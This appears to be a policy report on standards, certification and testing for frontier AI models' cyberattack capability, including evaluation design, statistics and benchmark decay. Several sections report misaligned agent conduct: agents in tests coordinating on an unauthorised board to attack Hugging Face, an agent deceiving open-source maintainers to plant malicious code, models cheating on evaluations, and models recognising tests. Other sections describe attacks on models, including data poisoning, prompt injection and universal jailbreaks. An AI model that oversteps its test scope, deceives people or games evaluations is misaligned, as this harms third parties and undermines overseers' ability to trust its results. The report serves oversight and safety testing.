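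The first AI Act standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, including governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standard gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with one article of the Act, but the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything" is too strong for a management standard. The standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission published its decision, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

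JTC 21's cybersecurity standard is further behind. The draft was due to go to public enquiry on 27 August 2025 but did not do so until 7 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* (2026). The enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start applying in August 2026, partly because the standards were delayed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards as one reason complying had become a heavier burden than expected. It entered into force on 27 July, days before the duties were originally due to apply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Hassabis's plan could run into the same problem if Congress set a date for compulsory testing before the body had working tests.

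### Protecting a model and testing what it can attack

The draft cybersecurity standard deals mainly with attacks on AI systems. In data poisoning, an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with ready-made components that a developer builds into its own model. Evasion uses an input designed to cause a mistake, such as a noise pattern that makes an image-recognition system misidentify a picture. In confidentiality attacks, the attacker studies a model's answers to extract secrets, such as its training data or parameters.

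CEN-CENELEC's draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out measures to prevent, detect and respond to each kind of attack, repair the damage and limit its effects. Providers also have to test their systems, including by having people attack them as an adversary would. They can replace a technique they cannot reasonably use if they justify the substitute in their technical documentation. ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on the same threats, was also still a draft when JTC 21 cited it in May.

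ETSI, a third European standards organisation, moved faster, announcing its standard EN 304 223 on 14 January (ETSI, 2026). It sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, including generative AI, against threats such as data poisoning and instructions hidden in material that a model reads. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), no earlier global standard set minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain across the whole life cycle.

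ETSI built its AI security standard on an earlier specification with 13 core principles, which it broke down into 72 smaller ones that a company can track. The principles cover design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. Anyone can download the standard for free, whereas DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft from JTC 21. But EVS, the Estonian standards organisation, lists no linked EU directive or regulation in its entry for the standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). Companies that follow it therefore do not get the legal presumption of compliance that an approved AI Act standard provides.

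A model could meet all these requirements and still be very good at breaking into other people's computers. JTC 21 defines cybersecurity for AI as resilience against malicious third parties who try to exploit the system's weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face does not fit this definition, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out during an OpenAI test. A developer could have followed the draft closely and still let its agents escape.

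The two subjects do overlap on safeguards. The draft covers prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions that make a system behave in ways it wasn't intended to. Some jailbreaks work this way, so a provider that defended well against prompt injection would also make it harder for criminals to get exploits from a guarded model. The subjects also overlap on stolen weights, because a thief could remove the safeguards altogether. The draft covers attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers but leaves ordinary server security to other standards.

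The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems, and a code of practice endorsed by the European Commission asks developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risk that their models will help with cyberattacks. But the code leaves developers to choose most of the tests, so two companies can both follow it and produce results that nobody can compare.

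### Who tests models and who shares information

In the United States, NIST writes voluntary guidance on AI risk, though its advice is often basic. In one playbook, cited by the National Law Review, NIST tells organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and put someone in charge of it. CAISI, NIST's testing office, deals with the dangers much more directly and can test for cyber, biological and other national-security risks. The June executive order set up separate classified cyber tests under the National Security Agency, so government testing is now divided between CAISI and the NSA.

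The UK AI Security Institute does similar work within the British government. It tests frontier models, often before release, and publishes some of its results, including some on cyberattacks. It also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, so that other testers can build on it. The institute is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model.

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023, publishes reports on how companies test and secure their models, and its members share information about threats and weaknesses in those models. It does not run tests that a member's model could fail. Three of its four founders are now planning SAFA, which suggests they want to do something the Forum does not.

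MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, is best known for benchmarks of how fast computers run AI. It also produces AILuminate, which measures how often chatbots give harmful answers to dangerous requests. AILuminate mostly tests a model's safeguards and does not put the model in a simulated network to see how far it gets. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that AI companies could pay MLCommons to build testing tools that every evaluator could share.

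| Organisation | Writes standards? | Tests models? | Shares information? | Main AI work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC (SC 42) | Yes | No | Through published standards | ISO/IEC 42001 on management; draft ISO/IEC 27090 on threats to AI |
| CEN and CENELEC (JTC 21) | Yes | No | Through published standards | EN 18286 on quality management, July 2026; draft on cybersecurity, May 2026 |
| ETSI | Yes | No | Through published standards | EN 304 223 on securing AI, announced January 2026 |
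| NIST | Yes, mostly voluntary for AI | Through CAISI | Yes | Guidance on AI risk |
| CAISI | Guidelines | Yes, by agreement | Some results | Tests of frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | No formal standards | Yes, by agreement | Some results and its testing software | Tests of frontier models, including for cyberattack |
| Frontier Model Forum | Good-practice reports | No | Yes, among members | Threat information and reports on testing |
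| MLCommons | Benchmarks | Yes, with its own benchmarks | Publishes results | AILuminate |

CAISI and the UK institute are the only organisations in the table whose main work includes testing what frontier models can attack. Both depend on developers for access to models before release, and neither issues a certificate that a customer or a court could rely on.

### Common Criteria and the problem of updates

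An AI body that issued certificates would have to decide what happens when a model changes, a problem computer security has dealt with for decades. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The maker describes what its product protects and which threats it resists, often using a shared set of requirements for products of that type. A licensed laboratory examines the design, tests the product and looks for weaknesses. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other member countries generally accept.

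An evaluation often takes many months, and a demanding one can take more than a year. The certificate covers a specific version and configuration of the product. If a customer turns on a function that the laboratory did not examine, the certificate no longer covers what the customer is running.

When the maker updates the product, it can send the authority an analysis of what changed. The authority can extend the certificate to the new version if the changes have little effect on security. For larger changes, the laboratory has to evaluate the product again but can reuse some of its earlier work. Certificates usually expire within five years because attackers learn new methods even if the product stays the same.

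AI developers would find it harder than firewall developers to show that a change was minor. A programmer who fixes a firewall's clock can usually point to the lines of code that changed and explain why the rest is unaffected. Further training changes weights throughout a model, and the developer cannot read the new weights to see what the model has learned. An AI standards body could allow small changes to the surrounding software without a full review, but it would probably have to rerun at least its most important attack tests after any further training.

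### How long it takes to certify encryption

The United States and Canada run a narrower scheme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. Many vendors need a certificate from the programme to sell encryption products to the US government. Private laboratories test each module against the FIPS 140 standard, currently FIPS 140-3. The programme then reviews their evidence and "validates third-party assertions" that the module meets the standard (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026).

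For example, the first version of the module for Go, a widely used programming language, joined NIST's public list on 20 May 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks the list day by day. Reviewers started on it 200 days later. The laboratory and the programme then settled the reviewers' comments, and the module received its certificate in late April 2026, about 11 months after joining the list. The sec-certs entries for two other modules show similar times, about 11 months for one from Intel and about 12 for one from Amazon.

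By then Go's developers had already shipped a newer module, version 1.26.0, which was only just entering the queue, as Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) explains. Geomys, which maintains the module, freezes a copy of the code from a particular Go release and submits it. Customers who need certified encryption can keep using the older copy while everyone else uses the new one. An automatic update can replace a certified version with an uncertified one, so CIQ's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* advises these customers to check which version is running.

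This arrangement can force customers to choose between a certificate and the latest security fixes. The validation programme has several shorter routes for changed modules, including one for fixing publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. An AI body would need a similar route so that developers could fix a serious jailbreak without waiting for a full review.

The queue has become much shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) contained 181 modules on 30 November, compared with 226 on 3 August in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*. Only 13 of the modules that NIST displayed were waiting for a review to begin, and nine had started waiting on 28 October or later. The other four came from SK hynix companies and had waited since 2025. NIST does not start a review until the laboratory has paid its fee, which may explain the delay for those four.

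The remaining steps still take months. Go's newer module joined the list on 22 April 2026, reached reviewers in July, and was still in the comments stage in mid-November. By the end of that month it had disappeared from the public list, so it had probably received its certificate, although it could be one of the nine entries whose details NIST hides. Another vendor submitted a module on 19 May and expected a certificate before the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), but NIST's list still showed it in the comments stage on 30 November. Six to seven months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for a module that entered the queue in spring 2026.

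That excludes the work before a module reaches the government. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that the whole process takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000. The time estimate may now be too high, because it assumes a wait of nearly two years before review, which no longer matches NIST's list.

Part of the improvement may have come from checking less. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, the programme started accepting modules under the new standard in 2022, but only 19 had completed the process by February 2024. The programme responded by issuing interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five and followed a less rigorous review, as atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) explains. In an October 2025 presentation for a testing laboratory, Lawlor (2025) estimated that the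 programme had about 15 staff. He reported that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened the process and that the programme now planned more focused reviews of some simpler modules, aiming to have no queue by mid-2026. NIST is also trying to automate the process with standard formats for test evidence, described in its *New Publication* (2026).

An ordinary certificate lasts five years. Go's first module, for example, is certified until 26 April 2031, according to NIST's *Certificate #5247*. A certificate can also lose its active status when NIST replaces the standard. The remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 were due to move to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. Organisations can still buy and use these modules for existing systems, according to a NIST notice quoted in atsec's *FIPS newsletter* (2020). An AI body could use a similar status to discourage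 new uses of a model that had passed only an outdated test, without making every customer switch it off at once.

Encryption is also much easier to test than cyber capability. A laboratory can give an encryption program a known input and compare the output with the correct answer. Testers have no such answer to compare against when they estimate how much damage a new model could do, and a model that fails a task may succeed with a better prompt or more attempts. An AI body seems unlikely to do equally careful work within 30 days if a small programme needs more than six months to review evidence about a well-understood product. It would probably have to test models throughout development and use the 30 days only for final checks.

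### What is left for a new body to do

The clearest gap is the lack of a common way to measure whether a model can carry out serious cyberattacks, and of an agreed result at which developers must strengthen safeguards or delay release. CAISI and the UK institute already have relevant tests, but the Council on Foreign Relations finds no industry standards for how companies should change their deployment of models in response to such results. A new body could write those standards and apply them to every frontier developer. It could also set rules for containing agents during tests, since the European drafters were mainly concerned with outside attackers.

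SAFA's plan to qualify auditors would fill a smaller gap, because ISO and IEC already have a standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for organisations that certify AI management systems. An auditor can meet that standard without knowing how to judge whether a model's exploit would work against a hardened browser. SAFA could add that technical requirement and leave the general rules on auditors' competence and impartiality to ISO and IEC.

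SAFA would mostly waste effort by writing its own standards for AI management or for defence against data poisoning. It could instead require developers to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and ETSI's standard, and update that requirement when better standards appear. The Frontier Model Forum already lets its members share information about threats, so SAFA would need to show why incident reports should go through a second organisation with many of the same members. One good reason would be that SAFA could collect reports from companies outside the Forum and pass them to governments.

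Some duplication in testing could be useful, because a second team may find an attack that the first missed. But the Council on Foreign Relations says the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier models well. If SAFA hired its testers away from CAISI, the total amount of testing in the United States would hardly increase.

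## Deciding which models to test and what counts as a pass

With so few qualified testers, a standards body cannot examine every new model. It needs an entry rule to determine which models require a review and a pass rule to determine what follows from the result. Amodei would base the entry rule on the computing power used to train a model, while Hassabis would base it on the model's benchmark scores. California's SB 53 combines computing power with the developer's revenue.

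### Compute, revenue or test scores

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model needs extra oversight above 10²⁵ operations, and SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of weights the model uses to process each token (a word or part of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. A model that uses one trillion weights and trains on 16 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold. The developer can calculate this before training begins, so it has months to prepare for a review.

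More training compute generally produces a more capable model, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used compute as one guide to which models to test in its first year. But compute is only loosely tied to capability. A developer could cut its training data from 17 trillion tokens to 16 trillion and hardly weaken the model. It could also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on much of the skill for a fraction of the compute. A threshold based on training compute also ignores the compute people use to run the model, which makes a large difference in hacking. And under such a threshold, a huge model with little hacking ability would need a full cyber review.

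SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers of such models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. This threshold spares start-ups and universities, and anyone with the accounts can check it. Revenue gives some indication of whether a developer can afford a review, but it doesn't measure anything about the model itself. A well-funded new lab could release a dangerous model before it had sold anything, and a company that gives its weights away may earn little from them. A developer near the limit could also delay invoices until January to stay below it.

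The best argument for Hassabis's choice is that benchmark scores come closest to measuring the danger itself. They also identify capable models that were cheap to train. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A benchmark threshold low enough to include those closed models would also have included GLM-5.2, regardless of its training cost.

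The drawback of a benchmark rule is that nobody knows a model's score until the model exists, and the score depends on how hard the tester tries. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the institute's six longest tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and always solved all six without the limit. If the rule had covered only models that always solved all six, a developer that ran its own test could have avoided it by keeping the limit. It could also submit an early version, or train the model to refuse hacking tasks and count each refusal as a failure. A benchmark rule therefore has to fix the test conditions, and preferably someone other than the developer should run the test.

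The June executive order also uses a benchmark, but it is classified. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the EU's published criteria. Secrecy makes it hard for developers to aim just below the threshold, but it also makes it hard for them to plan. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, points out that the order sets no deadlines for the government's answers and gives developers few ways to contest a designation.

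De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests borrowing a compromise from export control. For decades the US government published the encryption key lengths that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise publish a compute or capability threshold for reviewing AI models and keep the detailed tests classified. It would probably be best to use both thresholds and review any model that crosses either one. The compute threshold would give early warning of large models, and a short benchmark test would find small models that are unexpectedly strong. Some harmless models would be sent for review, but that would waste only a few weeks of testers' time, whereas a missed model could do serious damage.

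### A cyber evaluation from start to finish

A model's score on AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", depends on many design choices. The range imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines on four connected sub-networks. The model starts with access to the network and must move from machine to machine, stealing passwords and other credentials, until it can take data from a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

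The testers then decide what help the model gets. The same model would score lower with a clumsier setup. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard one. Software runs the model in a loop, where the model repeatedly picks a command and sees the result. The model has Kali Linux, a widely used collection of security tools, and some other cyber software. When the record of its work grows too long, the software condenses it so that the model can continue.

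The number of tokens a model may use matters just as much. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on the range, and the models it tested were still making progress when they reached that limit. On its narrow tasks it usually allows only 2.5 million, so that it can compare new models with old ones, and it acknowledges that this understates what the new ones can do. The low limit is suitable for studying trends, but safety decisions require the high one, because a 100-million-token run with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost only about $85, which many criminals could afford.

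AISI also asks developers to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. With the filters on, testers cannot tell from a score of zero whether the model is unable to hack or refused to. The filters are tested separately.

Testers must also choose whether to count only finished attacks or the steps completed. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished. A score that counted only finished attacks would rank Opus 4.6 equal to a model that failed at the first step. But step counts can mislead too. On Cooling Tower, a second test range built around industrial control systems, Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so its low score was weak evidence about whether it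 could attack industrial equipment.

Someone also has to check how the model reached its answer. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill the task was meant to measure.

The last step is to judge what the score implies about real-world attacks. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that success without cheating proves a model can do at least that much, but failure does not prove that it can't. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

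Tests on real products narrow this gap. The security company Irregular tests models on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no set route to the goal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even these tests cannot predict how many attacks will follow a release, since that also depends on who gets the model and how quickly the targets install patches.

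### What ten attempts can prove

In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in three. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's partners had also received the newer version, so the April result no longer described the model they were using.

Going from three to six sounds like a doubling of ability, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates that fit a small number of attempts:

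$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p̂* is the share of attempts that succeeded, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Three successes in ten give a range of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give about 31% to 83%. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time.

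The newer version probably was better, because it also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the earlier version had never done so. But a standards body that had to defend its decision in court would want more attempts. Suppose one model truly succeeds 30% of the time and another 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs:

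$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2(0.45)(0.55)} + 0.84\sqrt{(0.3)(0.7)+(0.6)(0.4)}\right)^2}{(0.6-0.3)^2} \approx 42$$

The 0.45 is the average of the two success rates. The calculation gives 42 attempts per model, about four times as many as AISI made. At $85 each, the 84 attempts for both models would cost roughly $7,000, though newer models may cost more to run. This is far less than the cost of training a frontier model, so a standards body could afford many more attempts than testers now make.

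Rare successes need even more. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time, and a tester may conclude that it cannot do the task. A criminal who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below some level *p*, a tester needs enough failures in a row that:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Ruling out a 10% success rate takes 29 straight failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Even then, the result applies only to the cyber range, tools and token limit used in the test.

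Testers can run fewer attempts by stopping when more would add little. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes free software that keeps testing where the result is uncertain and stops where it is already precise. It removed 57% to 97% of the planned attempts in an evaluation with 200 items and ten attempts at each, according to *Knowing When to Stop*. The reduction would be smaller on a range with only ten planned attempts. The software also requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a single rare success may be what testers are looking for.

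The decision to stop testing also affects who wins a dispute. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers make such decisions by their own criteria and don't have to disclose them. A standards body should set the number of attempts and the stopping rule before it sees any results. Otherwise a tester under pressure could stop after a good result or keep going after a bad one.

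A fixed limit can separate models whose scores are too close to distinguish reliably. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. With a limit of 70%, GPT-5.5 would have been above it and Mythos Preview below. Mythos Preview would also have been above the limit earlier, with the 73% it scored in AISI's April report, though perhaps on a slightly different set of tasks.

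### Combining capability, safeguards and access

A capability score would make a poor pass mark even if it were measured perfectly. Capping a model's hacking skill would limit its programming skill as well, and would keep the best bug-finding tools from defenders. Risk also depends on how a model is released, since one that is fairly safe behind strong filters can be very dangerous if anyone can download it freely.

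The capability score is more useful for deciding how strong the safeguards must be and who may use the model. A standards body could adopt a rule like this:

| Result with safeguards off | Result with safeguards on | Who gets the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on weakly defended networks, even with a large token budget | Ordinary filters work | The public |
| Succeeds on weakly defended networks | Skilled testers cannot get serious help with an attack in a fixed period | The public, with filters; vetted defenders may have fewer |
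| Succeeds on weakly defended networks | Testers get past the filters | Vetted defenders only, until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Succeeds on hardened and defended systems | Testers cannot get past the filters | The public, without the most dangerous functions; a small vetted group gets the rest |
| Succeeds on hardened and defended systems | Testers get past the filters | Nobody outside the developer and its testers |

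OpenAI's release of Astra roughly followed the fourth row, except that OpenAI made the judgement itself. For a model with downloadable weights, only the first column would count, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot withdraw the model after release.

This rule is more demanding than a single score because testers have to measure safeguards as carefully as capability. A good result also may not last. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A pass on safeguards should therefore expire after a few months, or as soon as someone demonstrates a serious jailbreak.

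The rule also depends on how well users are vetted. De Mooy notes that the US government never published its criteria for choosing which organisations got early access to models in the summer of 2026. Without published criteria, a firm that wanted to defend its network could lose out to one with better contacts.

A fourth factor is whether an agent attacks targets nobody asked it to. In September AISI found that Astra did so in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, it completed an unrequested attack on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported that month. Filters that block criminals' requests for an attack may do little against an agent that starts one on its own. A model with a high rate should therefore be restricted in where it may work unsupervised, even if it passes every other test. A low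 rate is weaker evidence, since models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### What fits into 30 days

Thirty days is enough to run existing tests, because a tester with enough computers can make many attempts at once. The 70 narrow tasks in AISI's comparison of open and closed models, with five attempts at each, need at most 875 million tokens. Forty-two attempts at The Last Ones need up to 4.2 billion tokens.

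People are likely to be the bottleneck, because they have to read the records of suspicious successes, try to get past the safeguards, and discuss the results with the developer. A workable schedule might be one week of capability tests, two weeks of testing safeguards and reading records, and a final week of retesting whatever the developer had fixed. If the developer trained the model further during the month, the testers would also need time to repeat the range.

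The month would not be long enough to build a new range or work out how to test a newly discovered danger. Testers would have to do this work earlier, ideally with access to versions of the model still in development.

A review also needs a rule for what happens if the testers haven't finished by day 30. Automatic release would reward a developer for answering questions slowly, while an open-ended delay would let the body hold back a product without giving a reason. Under the access tiers, the developer could instead release the model to vetted defenders on day 30 and to the public when the remaining tests were complete. The body should have to state which tests were outstanding and set a date for finishing them.

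### When agents under test reached real systems

Testing caused some of the most serious AI security incidents of 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

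AISI had its own incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by deceiving its maintainers, one of whom spotted the code and refused it. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test, but acknowledged that in several cases little besides human vigilance had prevented it.

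AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models, so the agents had not escaped. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access each time, and is building controls that limit which outside systems an agent can reach. A standards body should require the same justification from the start.

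It should also monitor its tests as they run. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it on 28 July, and only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. Software that could block an out-of-scope action immediately would have stopped the activity up to three days sooner.

In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the problem worse by leading the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its limits. Testers should confirm that each task has a permitted solution and tell the agent plainly what is off limits. This alone would not be enough, because some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

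Agents also need to be separate from one another. In the AISI incident, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Such sharing increases the danger and makes the statistics unreliable, since the Wilson interval assumes independent attempts. Ten successes that all rely on one agent's discovery are much weaker evidence than ten separate ones.

Before testing a powerful model, the body should attack its own test platform. When AISI tried this, one model used less than £150 in tokens to find a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Outsiders would have strong reasons to look for such routes too. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with early access to every leading lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets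 for spies.

Tighter containment makes a test less realistic, and an agent without internet access may look weaker than it is. Testers can restore some realism by simulating the outside world, as AISI did when it tested Astra in September. But the simulation has to be convincing. In an earlier experiment, AISI tried to hide from an agent in a closed environment where it was running, but the agent still identified the institute by name. Some tests may therefore need limited contact with real systems, whose owners should have to agree first.

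AISI disclosed its mistakes publicly, contacted the people affected and asked METR to work with it on an outside review. A standards body should have to do all of this within a fixed time. Otherwise, it would decide for itself how serious its own accidents were while asking developers to report theirs.

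## Keeping tests valid as models improve

A rule that ties access to test results depends on valid tests, and tests of AI models quickly lose their validity. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on a popular coding test and recommended a replacement, but it later withdrew that recommendation. A standards body would have the same problem with its cyber tests, and an outdated test could lead the body to pass a dangerous model.

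### How a test loses its value

Cybench is a public set of hacking challenges in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a small cybersecurity model, tracks scores on 33 of these challenges, with three attempts allowed at each. Over two years of releases, the best systems went from solving under 20% to over 80%, by which point the test was saturated. A model called alias3 solved 28 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 27, a difference that could easily be luck.

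A test may miss much of models' progress once they score near its maximum. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% in February 2026. By August the best reported score was GPT-5.6 Sol's 93%, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). Anyone relying on CVE-Bench would have thought that hacking ability had almost stopped improving, even though models finished AISI's cyber ranges for the first time that year.

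A model can also score well because the answers were in its training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, and a model solves one if its code passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that every frontier model tested could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could recite the problem and the line numbers of the fix from a task's ID number alone. Cyber tests built from published vulnerabilities have the same weakness, because the fixes and often the exploits are also public.

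Developers can train to a test without seeing any answers. CyberGym, another public hacking test, has 1,507 tasks, which is too many to run after every change to a model. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a September report on training hacking models, says its developers chose 200 representative tasks, used them to check each new version, and studied the failures by hand. They then reported a score on the whole test. This is a sensible way to build a model, but whenever developers keep a change because it raised the CyberGym score, they fit the model a little more closely to CyberGym. The final score may therefore overstate how well the model would do on unfamiliar software.

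Some tests are wrong. Frontier models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended in February, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks and estimated that about 30% were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). Some tasks required details that the instructions never mentioned, while others let an incomplete fix pass. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that passed 80% must have passed broken tasks making up at least a tenth of the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

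Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. One SWE-bench Verified task required a new parameter that the instructions did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 remembered the parameter from the software's release notes and wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior" (OpenAI). This case was harmless, but a model that recognises a safety test could behave better than it would with real users, or hack less well than it can. It is also dangerous for an agent to mistake a real network for a simulation, because it may then see no reason not to attack.

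### How often tests would have to change

AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the doubling time is *D* months, the length grows over *t* months by a factor of:

$$2^{t/D}$$

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | Growth in a year | Growth in 3 years |
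|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI's estimate of November 2025) | 1.3 times | 2.8 times | 23 times |
| 5.0 months (slowest result if AISI leaves out one model) | 1.5 times | 5.3 times | 150 times |
| 4.7 months (AISI's estimate of February 2026) | 1.6 times | 5.9 times | 200 times |
| 4.1 months (fastest result if AISI leaves out one model) | 1.7 times | 7.6 times | 440 times |

At the February rate, models that can do one-hour tasks today could do tasks of about an hour and a half after one quarter, nearly six hours after a year, and 200 hours, or five working weeks, after three years. A test that includes some tasks too difficult for today's models could stay valid for a quarter, but probably not for a year, and a three-year cycle would be far too long.

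Test designers also have to plan for more capable models. If a new cyber range takes six months to build and is then used for three months, it has to challenge the models available nine months from the start of work. Its hardest tasks should therefore be almost four times as long as those that current models can manage.

The doubling time is uncertain. AISI's tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering, which cover only part of a real attack. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more. Without AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate the length of task they could complete. However, METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

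A bigger problem is that the next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were far above the trend. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, which is 45 times as long. On the February trend, models should have needed about 26 months to get from one to the other:

$$4.7 \times \log_2(45) \approx 26$$

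By May 2026, about eight months after Sonnet 4.5's release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the most capable model at hacking at the time, so the true improvement could be smaller. Even so, a standards body that had planned its revisions around the trend would have run out of difficult tasks more than a year early.

### What quarterly replacement costs

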